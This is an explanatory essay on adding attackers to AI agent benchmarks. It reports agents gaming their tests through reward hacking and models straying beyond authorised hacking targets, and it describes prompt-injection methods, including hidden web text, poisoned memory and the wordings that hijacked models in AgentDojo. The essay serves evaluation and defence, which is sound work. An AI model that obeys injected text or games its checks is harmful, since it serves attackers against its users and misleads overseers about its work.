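# Should Agent Benchmarks Include Adversarial Environments by Default?

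## What agent benchmarks test and how an environment can be hostile

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent benchmark is a standard set of such tasks and a way to check whether the agent completed them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and researchers use the scores to compare models. Most agent benchmarks are benign, meaning that nothing in the test environment is designed to mislead or hijack the agent. In real use, agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, some of whom would gain from misleading the agent. A smaller group of benchmarks therefore puts an attacker into the environment.

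The two groups have developed largely separately. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) classifies 283 benchmarks and puts agent safety under its own heading, alongside three for agent skills.

### Agents and harnesses

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state over several turns, plans and carries out a series of actions, and changes the environment through tools or messages to other agents. Because an agent can change its environment, tricking it can do more harm than getting a chatbot to write a bad answer. For example, an agent with access to a bank account could be tricked into sending money.

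A model produces only text, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to do any of this. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to use one, for instance to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the model's context (the text the model receives as input) and prompts the model for the next step. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or steps.

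A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench team. The gap was far larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in a provider-neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's harness changed two settings to reflect real-world performance more closely. Security results should depend on the harness too, since it determines which outside text reaches the model and which actions need a person's approval.

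### The parts of a benchmark

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work and has the usual parts of an agent benchmark. Each task has a written instruction and an environment, which is a sealed-off computer with the files and programs the job requires. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution to show that the task is possible, and a set of tests. The tests determine success by inspecting what the agent left behind.

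For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team moved the success check to a second, isolated computer and copied the agent's output there, which prevents many kinds of tampering with the result. A leaderboard ranks the entrants. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page explains that the usual score is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over several runs of the whole set.

Success checks vary in strictness. OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, has an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. Its leaderboard gives both the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint and the average share of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* chart uses the first, stricter figure. An agent that gets most of the way through every task but never passes every checkpoint can have a high average and still score zero on the stricter figure.

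### The main benign benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in research on agents. In WebArena, the agent uses a browser to do tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The original OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. In tau-bench, a second language model plays a customer, and the agent must use a company's database to resolve the request without breaking the company's written rules. In SWE-bench, the agent receives a code repository and a problem report from GitHub and must write a change that passes the project's tests. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at the command line to produce results as varied as a database snapshot, a formal proof and a music score.

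Models have caught up with the early benchmarks, and designers have written harder ones. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 long workflows, each of which takes a person a median of about 1.6 hours. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 hand-checked problems. SWE-bench Pro, according to Agentpedia, draws on active repositories and requires larger changes. FrontierCode 2.0 requires the agent to write a patch good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Terminal-Bench now changes continuously. For version 4.0, its team allowed eight hours per task and dropped two tasks that every current model solved five times out of five.

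The scores below come from four sources. R&D World (2026) collected developers' figures in June, and OpenAI's launch table dates from September. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page also lists the leaders on several other tests. The newest figures come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), a report on the November launch.

| Benchmark | Top score listed | Model | Source |
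|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World |
| Senior SWE-bench | 39.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Snorkel AI |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Franzen |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Franzen |
| OSWorld-Verified (a revision of the original) | 85.4% | Claude Mythos Preview | R&D World |
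| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed in full | 44.3% | Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit, offline tasks only | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

The two OSWorld 2.0 rows use different scoring rules and different sets of tasks, so they do not show that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 by 28 points. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the offline tasks with partial credit. OpenAI has also released a successor to GPT-6 Astra since September, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use among the improvements.

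OpenAI's September table doesn't include WebArena or tau-bench. A later version of tau-bench, in which the agent handles customer service by telephone, was still in use in mid-2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 set the best result on it. Anthropic's November comparison included a business automation test, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%.

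### How one email can redirect an agent

Hostile benchmarks most often simulate indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads while working for someone else. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails. The harness puts that request into the model's context, along with descriptions of the tools for reading and sending mail. The model calls the reading tool, and the harness returns the text of every new message.

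Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the agent to first forward the latest letter from the user's bank to an outside address. The harness places this sentence in the same context as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Many models still recognise that the sentence has no authority. If a model fails to, it calls the sending tool, and the harness carries out the call with the user's own permissions.

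The agent then returns to its task and writes a good summary. The user may notice nothing, and a benign benchmark would mark the run as a success because it checks only the summary, not the outbox. To catch the attack, the designer needs a second check for whether the attacker succeeded.

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from outside the laboratory, the EchoLeak flaw of mid-2025. Emails containing specially written text could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

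### Four sources of trouble

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants. In the email example, the attacker controls one message in the inbox, but not the rest of the mail, the user's request or the harness. The attacker knows or guesses that an agent will read the message, and wants a private letter. Changing any of these conditions gives a different test, and a result under one threat model is weak evidence of how an agent will behave under another.

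**A malicious user** types the attack straight into the conversation, which researchers call direct prompt injection. Chhabra and colleagues describe a customer support chatbot that an attacker persuades to ignore its guidelines, pull confidential data from internal systems and send emails. The victim is usually the company that runs the agent. Tau-bench comes close to this, because its simulated customers sometimes press for things the rules forbid, but they aren't trying to take over the agent.

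**Malicious content** reaches the agent through something it reads, such as a web page, document or message. The attacker owns or supplies that material, and the user is honest and often the victim. Attackers can hide the text from people but keep it readable to the agent, for example by putting it in parts of a web page's code that the browser does not display.

**A compromised tool or memory** is harder to spot because the agent has more reason to trust it. Chu describes a malicious tool server that looks legitimate but hides instructions in its tool descriptions. In another case, a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search corrupts its long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. A helper agent can also pass an attack on to the agents that rely on it. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions,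 so even adversarial benchmarks leave out much of this category.

**Ordinary faults** occur without an attacker. A user can word a request badly, or an agent can drift from its original instructions over a long conversation. Chhabra and colleagues classify such cases as "non-intentional" prompt injection, an awkward label for test design because only an attacker searches for the agent's weakest point.

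The benchmark itself can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of all 19 agents, by up to 12 percentage points, but barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Experiments can determine whether attacks also lower scores without much changing the ranking.

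### Agents that game their own tests

Benchmark designers also worry that the agent will attack the test. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* defines reward hacking as a model using a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task should measure. Most often, the agent finds the solution on the internet. The Terminal-Bench team scores such runs zero.

Reward hacking is common. In an audit of 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, from the task description alone. Research on reward hacking also uses the word "adversarial", as this title does, so readers can easily confuse it with research on adversarial environments. In reward hacking, the agent attacks the benchmark, whereas in an adversarial environment, an attacker tries to control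 the agent through a user, tool, document or web page.

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes a related test, in which the company gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would stray beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is useful evidence about an agent's restraint, but nobody in the test was trying to lead the models astray. Similarly, a tamper-proof success check protects the score but doesn't show whether the agent would obey a stranger's email.

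### Three measures

Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures for comparing an agent's work with and without an attacker. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and does nothing for the attacker. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

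A hypothetical test has ten user tasks and five attacker goals. Without an attack, the agent completes eight of the ten tasks, so its benign utility is 80%. Pairing every task with every goal gives 50 attacked runs. In 30 of them, the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, so its utility under attack is 60%. In ten, it carries out the attacker's goal, so the attack success rate is 20%. In the other ten, it does neither, perhaps because it detected something odd and stopped, or because it lost track of the task.

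An attack success rate means little without a utility figure beside it, because an agent that refused every request would have a rate of zero and be useless. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated over attempts or pairs. If the attacker tries three wordings on each of the 50 pairs, and each wording works on ten pairs with no overlap, the attack success rate over attempts is 30 out of 150, still 20%. But at least one wording worked on 30 of the 50 pairs, so the rate over pairs is 60%. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count by pairs, to represent an attacker who picks the best attack for each case.

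Designers can therefore measure how well an agent works under attack with much the same tasks and checks they already use. People disagree about whether designers should do so by default, and about what "by default" would require. Much of the answer depends on whether attacks change which agents perform best, and on whether agents that withstand attacks in tests also withstand them in real use.

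## Arguments for and against testing under attack by default

Proposals to make adversarial testing the default take four forms, which differ in the results a leaderboard would show. An objection that defeats one form may not apply to another.

### Four meanings of "by default"

Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks when nobody attacks. Under attack, it completes 55% correctly and carries out the attacker's goal in 20% of runs. Agent B is weaker but more careful. It completes 72% of its tasks without an attack and 66% under attack, and it carries out the attacker's goal in 4% of the attacked runs.

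| Meaning of "by default" | Entry for agent A | Entry for agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Blended score (here, the average of benign utility and the share of attacked runs in which the attacker fails) | 80 | 84 |
| Paired reporting: the same tasks with and without attacks | 80% and 55% | 72% and 66% |
| Separate security test beside the capability score | 80%, plus a result from a different test | 72%, plus a result from a different test |
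| Security threshold (here, an attack success rate of at most 5% of attacked runs) | Not ranked | 72% |

Working versions of all four exist. GuardedJoint, a formula explained below, is a blended score. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) provides paired reporting through software that wraps around an existing benchmark such as tau-bench. The tester marks which parts of the environment an attacker could control, and the software inserts attacks there and records task success with and without them.

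*SkillTester* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests security separately when it rates "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Each skill gets a utility score from ordinary tasks and a security score from probes, such as an attempt to make it leak an access key. It also gets a label of Pass, Caution or Risky.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds to rate each released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. No agent can earn more than two stripes until evidence from actual runs demonstrates its safety behaviours.

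### Reading a benign score as a forecast

The main argument for all four proposals is that many deployed agents read material written by strangers, so a score from a test without attacks measures performance under conditions they will not always meet. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on what people use it for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes one account in which validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a score should state the conclusion and the conditions under which it holds.

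Agent A's result shows that it completes 80% of these tasks when nobody interferes. To conclude that it will complete about 80% of the jobs a buyer's staff give it, the buyer must also assume, among other things, that the workplace is no more hostile than the test. The buyer needs the score to predict performance in deployment, a property that *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity.

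Buyers have reason to want a forecast. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, a proposal from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, list choosing which system to deploy as one use of a benchmark. They warn that most current benchmarks serve research and are unreliable for that decision. Their list describes what buyers need but doesn't measure how many treat a leaderboard as a forecast.

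In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) treat an agent's score in a benign environment as an upper limit on its real-world performance. When they added up to four hazards to each task's simulated apps, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Only one of the hazards, text planted in a record to redirect the agent, is a standard prompt injection. The others include a tool that fails without showing whether an action took effect, and a contact who asks for a change that only the user should authorise.

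The lower figure isn't a forecast either, because few users face every hazard on every task. If the simulated tasks resemble a user's own, the real success rate should fall between the two figures, closer to the lower one the more often hazards occur. For attacks, this frequency is the exposure rate, the share of an agent's real tasks in which it meets an attacker. The validity argument therefore supports measuring both conditions, because replacing benign tests with hostile ones would understate the success rate.

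*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that competence cannot be decoupled from robustness, because an agent that excels in a sandbox may fail catastrophically under attack. But an agent can excel in one setting and fail in the other only if the two qualities are separate, so a single score would not capture both. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat them as separate and note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. Their study covers ordinary variation and faults but not attacks, so it supports the separation only by analogy.

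### Declaring what a score compares

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the benign test needs only a more accurate label. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) gives the most developed version of this reply. In its example, two models score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the better harness may explain the gap. If the tester varies the conditions around one system, the results measure robustness. Leaderboards can report all three kinds of result as "agent performance".

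Zhu and colleagues want every leaderboard to declare a "candidate boundary" and a "condition policy". The candidate boundary defines what is competing, either a model in a standard harness or a complete system. The condition policy specifies whether the tester holds everything outside that boundary fixed, matches it across candidates or varies it on purpose. They compare this with motor racing, where an engine's test-bench result and a Formula 1 lap time are both valid measurements, but the lap time also reflects the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

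The paper says little about attackers, and its limitations section leaves safety-focused evaluations to further study, but its distinctions still apply. An attacker's email is a condition outside the candidate. A filter that removes suspicious text from incoming mail is part of the harness, so a comparison of models should give every model the same filter or none. In a comparison of finished products, the filter is part of the product, and its maker deserves the credit. If an attack success rate is reported without describing the harness, readers can credit the model for attacks that the harness blocked.

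Zhu and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should keep separate tracks for models and for complete systems, report robustness as a layer within each, and never merge the results into a single ranking. This rules out a blended score as the headline figure. Paired reporting is close to what they recommend, and a separate security test also fits if it specifies the candidate and conditions. A threshold needs more care, because a list of passing agents doesn't show which attacks they faced.

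### What a single number hides

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, designed GuardedJoint to score a guard that inspects an agent's final tool call and either allows or rejects it. Some of the calls are malicious because the tool is compromised, and the rest are normal. The score uses four rates:

- BMR, the blocked malicious rate, is the share of malicious calls that the guard rejects.
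- AMR, the accepted malicious rate, is the share of malicious calls that it allows, so AMR = 1 − BMR.
- ACNR, the accepted normal rate, is the share of normal calls that it allows.
- RNR, the rejected normal rate, is the share of normal calls that it rejects, so RNR = 1 − ACNR.

The formula is:

GuardedJoint = max(0, (BMR + ACNR)/2 − ρ × AMR − RNR)

The first term is the average success on the two kinds of call. The formula then subtracts a penalty for each kind of error and raises any negative result to zero. The number ρ (rho) sets the penalty for allowing malicious calls, and Yan and colleagues use 1.5.

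| Behaviour | BMR | AMR | ACNR | RNR | Calculation with ρ = 1.5 | GuardedJoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every call | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Accepts every call | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 − 1.5 − 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time on each kind | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.65 | 0.65 |

A plain average would give 0.5 to an agent that refuses everything and to one that accepts everything. GuardedJoint's main attraction is that it gives both zero.

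But readers can't tell from a zero which kind of failure occurred. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a guard, it rejected 80.4% of normal calls and allowed 22.2% of malicious ones. A keyword filter rejected only 1.5% of normal calls and allowed 93.3% of malicious ones. Both scored zero, although the GPT-5.4 guard needs to be more permissive and the keyword filter far stricter. Yan and colleagues fix this problem by printing the separate error rates beside the combined score.

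The choice of ρ also contains a value judgement. Because BMR = 1 − AMR and ACNR = 1 − RNR, the formula simplifies, whenever the result is positive, to:

GuardedJoint = 1 − (ρ + 0.5) × AMR − 1.5 × RNR

With ρ = 1.5, the AMR has a weight of 2 and the RNR a weight of 1.5. Because each rate is calculated within its own kind of call, the formula favors security much more strongly than these weights suggest when malicious calls are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is malicious. Allowing it raises the AMR from 0 to 1, which lowers the score by 2 points. Rejecting one of the 999 normal calls lowers the score by 1.5/999, or about 0.0015 points. One accepted attack therefore lowers the score as much as roughly 1,330 needless refusals. If half of all calls were malicious, the ratio would be only 1.33.

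The right ratio depends on what the user stands to lose. A bank might accept 1,330 needless refusals to stop one fraudulent transfer. Someone whose agent sorts holiday photos would probably switch the guard off. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that 1.5 is an assumption about deployment costs.

The choice of ρ can also change how guards rank. A guard built on the model Qwen2.5-7B had an AMR of 9.6% and an RNR of 10.6%, while one built on Llama-3.1-8B had 4.6% and 18.8%. Under the formula, the Qwen guard scores higher at ρ = 1.5 (0.649 to 0.626), and the Llama guard scores higher at ρ = 3 (0.557 to 0.505). Yan and colleagues describe the ranking as stable for ρ from 0.5 to 3, but two pairs of guards swap places at ρ = 3 in their own table. Several of the table's values for that range also differ from what the formula gives.

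Rabanser and colleagues object to averaging safety with other qualities, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, which supports using a safety threshold.

On the other side, there is some evidence that a composite score can reflect expert opinion better than accuracy does. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, which combines cost, speed, task performance, assurance and reliability. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with readiness ratings from 15 people who lead deployments at companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. However, the ratings don't measure how agents performed after deployment, and the improvement could come from including cost or speed rather than security.

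The objection about hidden failures rules out reporting a blended score alone. Paired reporting avoids the problem because it keeps the two figures separate. A separate security test mostly avoids it, although its result can also be a blend. Wang and colleagues average three groups of security probes and label any score from 80 to just under 100 "Caution". If the groups count equally, a skill that passes every probe in two groups but fails 60% of the probes on protecting sensitive data scores 80 and avoids the "Risky" label.

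A threshold keeps security out of the average, but someone has to choose its value. When Naik and colleagues applied their scale to 30 public agent repositories, the levels depended on the thresholds rather than the scoring weights. They have not yet calibrated the scale's settings, so the thresholds are set by judgement, much as ρ is.

### Agents that meet no attacker

Some agents never read untrusted content. A company might run one on an isolated machine to reorganise the company's code, and that agent's resistance to hostile email would matter little. Boisvert and colleagues accept that some agents may run in fully secure environments, but point out that the user may still be malicious, in which case the tester should put the attack into the conversation. Testers should therefore ask which threat model applies even when the agent is isolated.

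The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. In one comparison on tau-bench, Boisvert and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 2.7% of tasks when the customer was malicious and 39.1% when the product catalogue was malicious. The models were from 2024, so these rates are out of date. No agent in their study was the most secure against every kind of attacker.

This is an argument against a blended score and a universal threshold, since both apply a single threat model to every buyer. With paired reporting, the company with the isolated machine can read only the benign results. It can ignore a separate security test just as easily, although somebody still has to pay for running the attacks. A threshold is still defensible if it applies to a stated use, such as browsing the open web.

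McGregor and colleagues tie their thresholds to particular tasks in this way, but they test security only after an agent has shown that it can do the task, stay within its limits, protect confidential information, obey its user and handle unusual circumstances. They reason that few people will care whether an agent is secure if it can't do the job, and that agents that fail the earlier tests are rarely secure. In an illustrative table from MLCommons, a fictional product called BodegaBot scores 90% for capability and 23% for handling unusual circumstances, and is "not eligible" for the security test. This order saves effort, but it lets an agent have a published capability score and no security result, which supporters of testing under attack by default want to prevent.

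### Security keeps changing

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) argues that a fixed security benchmark soon measures only how well agents handle old problems. The paper is mainly about agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software. In this work, defenders patch known flaws while attackers find new ones, and developers may train models on the published tests. The paper gives the earlier example of datasets for detecting network intrusions, which were obsolete within two years of their release but stayed in wide use for over a decade.

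The argument applies to prompt injection too. Once a benchmark publishes its attacks, a developer can train a model to recognise their wording, and a lower attack success rate may then reflect only that training. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a security benchmark like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that its maintainers update as conditions change. They would keep a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and add a changing set of recent ones. They also want testers to run each task several times and report the worst result as well as the average.

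Frequent updates make scores harder to compare, because an agent that faced March's attacks took a different test from one that faced September's. To keep scores comparable, Zhu and colleagues propose that the benchmark's maintainers run a few of the same agents on both versions. If all the scores shift by a similar amount and the agents' ranking stays the same, the maintainers can present the two versions as one linked series. Otherwise, readers should treat them as different tests.

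Attacks become outdated, so every security result should have an expiry date, whichever of the four forms it takes. This is not a reason to prefer benign benchmarks, which also become outdated. The problem is hardest to see with a threshold, because an agent that passed last year keeps its place on the leaderboard after the attacks have become easy. In a blended score, every agent drifts towards full marks for security, and the ranking goes back to measuring capability. With paired reporting, the two columns converge. That might mean that agents have become robust or that the attacks are stale, but readers can at least see that something has changed.

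### What a pass can prove

Zhu and colleagues concede that no finite set of altered conditions can establish robustness in every setting. For attacks, this means that one success proves a weakness exists, but another attack could still succeed after 300 have failed.

If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, provided that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones. Real attackers break this condition because they search for attacks the test left out. Benign benchmarks are also incomplete. The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 don't prove that an agent can do all command-line work, but ordinary users don't choose new tasks to make the agent fail.

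This rules out using a threshold to certify that an agent is secure. A threshold could still serve as a minimum requirement, which would exclude agents that fall for well-known attacks but would not show that the remaining agents are secure. Paired reporting and a separate security test also remain workable, as long as evaluators list the attacks used for each result.

### Same tasks or separate probes

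Paired reporting and a separate security test withstand the objections best, and each can detect things that the other misses. For example, an agent that abandons its work whenever it reads a suspicious sentence would do well on a benign benchmark, which contains no such sentences, and could also pass every security probe, because it never obeys the attacker. Only running the same tasks under attack would show how much work it fails to finish. This failure matters because anyone could stop such an agent by sending it an email.

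Abdelnabi and colleagues report a similar gap for agents that do security work. They know of no benchmark that tests whether such an agent is both effective and safe to deploy.

Separate probes have practical advantages. Their designers can include attacks that don't fit into an ordinary task, such as slowly corrupting an agent's memory. They can also replace old attacks without changing the capability benchmark, so agents' capability scores stay comparable from year to year.

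## Experiments that run the same tasks with and without an attacker

If an agent does the same tasks with and without an attacker, task difficulty affects both scores equally, so the gap between them measures the damage the attack does. AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark in which Debenedetti and colleagues defined the three measures described earlier, applies this design to office work and similar jobs. Later software adds attackers to benchmarks that had none.

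### How AgentDojo pairs its runs

AgentDojo simulates an office, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own data and tools. Some of the data, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page, is a placeholder. For an attacked run, the software fills the placeholders with the attacker's text and changes nothing else.

The choice of placeholder matters because an attack can work only if the agent reads it. The designers therefore recorded a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, and the software puts the attack in data that those calls return. An agent that does the task in the expected way will read the attack. This makes the test efficient, but it also means the agent encounters attacks far more often than it would in ordinary use.

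One user task at the bank is to pay a bill described in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo combines every user task with every attacker goal from the same workplace:

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
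| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, one piece of code checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both compare the data before and after the run. For instance, if the goal was to steal a security code, the second check can look for an email to the attacker containing that security code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the results, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

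With GPT-4o in 2024, the 629 attacked runs cost about $35, compared with about $4 for the 97 benign runs.

### The 2024 results

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models against one fixed attack. The attacker's text posed as an important message from the user, addressed the model by name and told it to carry out the attacker's goal before returning to the original task. These are the results for the four most capable models and the two least capable:

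| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate (share of attacked runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack, according to the paper's summary. Across all models, losses ranged from zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 27 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

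The attack also erased Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead. It was 9 points ahead without an attack, but under attack it came third among the top four models, behind GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The data can't show which of the four was best under attack, because their scores were within 4 points of each other and each had a margin of error of about 4 points.

Stronger models of that time were generally easier to hijack, although Claude 3 Opus had the third-highest benign utility and one of the lower attack success rates. Ten models from one period aren't enough to show how skill and security relate in general. Command R+ almost never carried out the attacker's goal, but it also failed three quarters of the ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when the injection works. Such capability failures make a weak agent look secure.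 A tester can detect them by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and checking whether it can complete it.

Results also varied greatly between workplaces. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent's tools returned. The attacker never achieved one goal at the travel agency, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

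The wording of the attack mattered even more. A plain "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal worked on GPT-4o in 3.7% of attacked runs, an order to ignore previous instructions worked in 5.4%, and the "important message" worked in 57.7%. Using the wrong name for the user cut the success of one version from 45.8% to 23.2%. A tester who had tried only the first two wordings would have concluded that GPT-4o was fairly secure. An AgentDojo result is therefore incomplete unless it names the attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out at the launch that the benchmark has no fixed injections.

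A high utility under attack shows that the agent finished its work, but it may also have helped the attacker. The paper's definition excludes any run in which the agent did something for the attacker. Yet in the paper's test of defences, undefended GPT-4o has a utility under attack of 50.0% and an attack success rate of 57.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so some runs must count towards both. (The 57.7% also conflicts with the 47.7% in the table above, although both seem to describe the same attack.) *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, uses AgentDojo and notes that the benchmark's measures can overlap.

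### More recent AgentDojo scores

Several newer models do much better. *GRAD* (2026), a paper on defending agents, includes a small test of DeepSeek Flash without a defence. The agent completed 34 of 35 tasks without an attack and 65 of 70 under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal once. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the benchmark, reports that a fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which completed 89.5% of tasks without an attack.

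In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks. When the attacker's instructions arrived in a tool's output, as in the original benchmark, GPT-5.4 followed them in none of 403 runs. The attack success rate against GPT-4.1, an older model, averaged 54.9% across AgentDojo's four environments.

Newer models don't always score better. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists an AgentDojo attack success rate of 5% for the version that reasons before answering and 1% for the version that doesn't. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published five months later, lists 33%. It's unclear from the rates alone whether the newer model is easier to hijack or xAI used a stronger attack or a different harness.

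The benchmark has also grown, from 629 attacked cases to 949 in the version used in *SecOPD*, and all 320 added cases are in the office. Office cases now make up 59% of the total, up from 38%, so an agent's overall attack success rate can change between versions even if the agent behaves the same way.

A model that resists nearly every injection on AgentDojo can still be vulnerable elsewhere. *RATION* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may access, tested GPT-5.4 without a defence on DTap, a newer set of tasks. Attacks succeeded 1.9% to 69.7% of the time, depending on the type of work. GPT-5.4's perfect result on tool outputs in AgentDojo therefore depends at least as much on the attack as on the model.

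### Adding attackers to existing benchmarks

AgentDojo has its own tasks, whereas DoomArena, the software by Boisvert and colleagues described earlier, adds attacks to existing benchmarks. A benchmark's software normally has one function that starts a task and another that carries out the agent's next action and returns the result. DoomArena replaces these with versions that can add the attacker's text to the result before the agent sees it. The tasks and success checks remain the same.

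The tester specifies three things: the part of the environment the attacker controls, the attack, and the test for whether it succeeded. If the attacker is an airline customer, these might be the customer's messages, an attempt at persuasion, and a check for whether the agent issued a refund. To test a malicious shop catalogue instead, the tester changes these settings without changing the benchmark.

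Boisvert and colleagues used this software with tau-bench and BrowserGym, which runs web agents on eight benchmarks, including WebArena. In the browser tests, the attacker bought advertising space on a forum or in a shop. Some adverts were banners with the attack in their hidden text description, and others were pop-up windows with hidden instructions. The rates below are the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

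| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, malicious customer | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| Retail, malicious catalogue | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Forum, banner advert | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Shop, banner advert | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Shop, pop-up advert | 92.7% | 42.7% |

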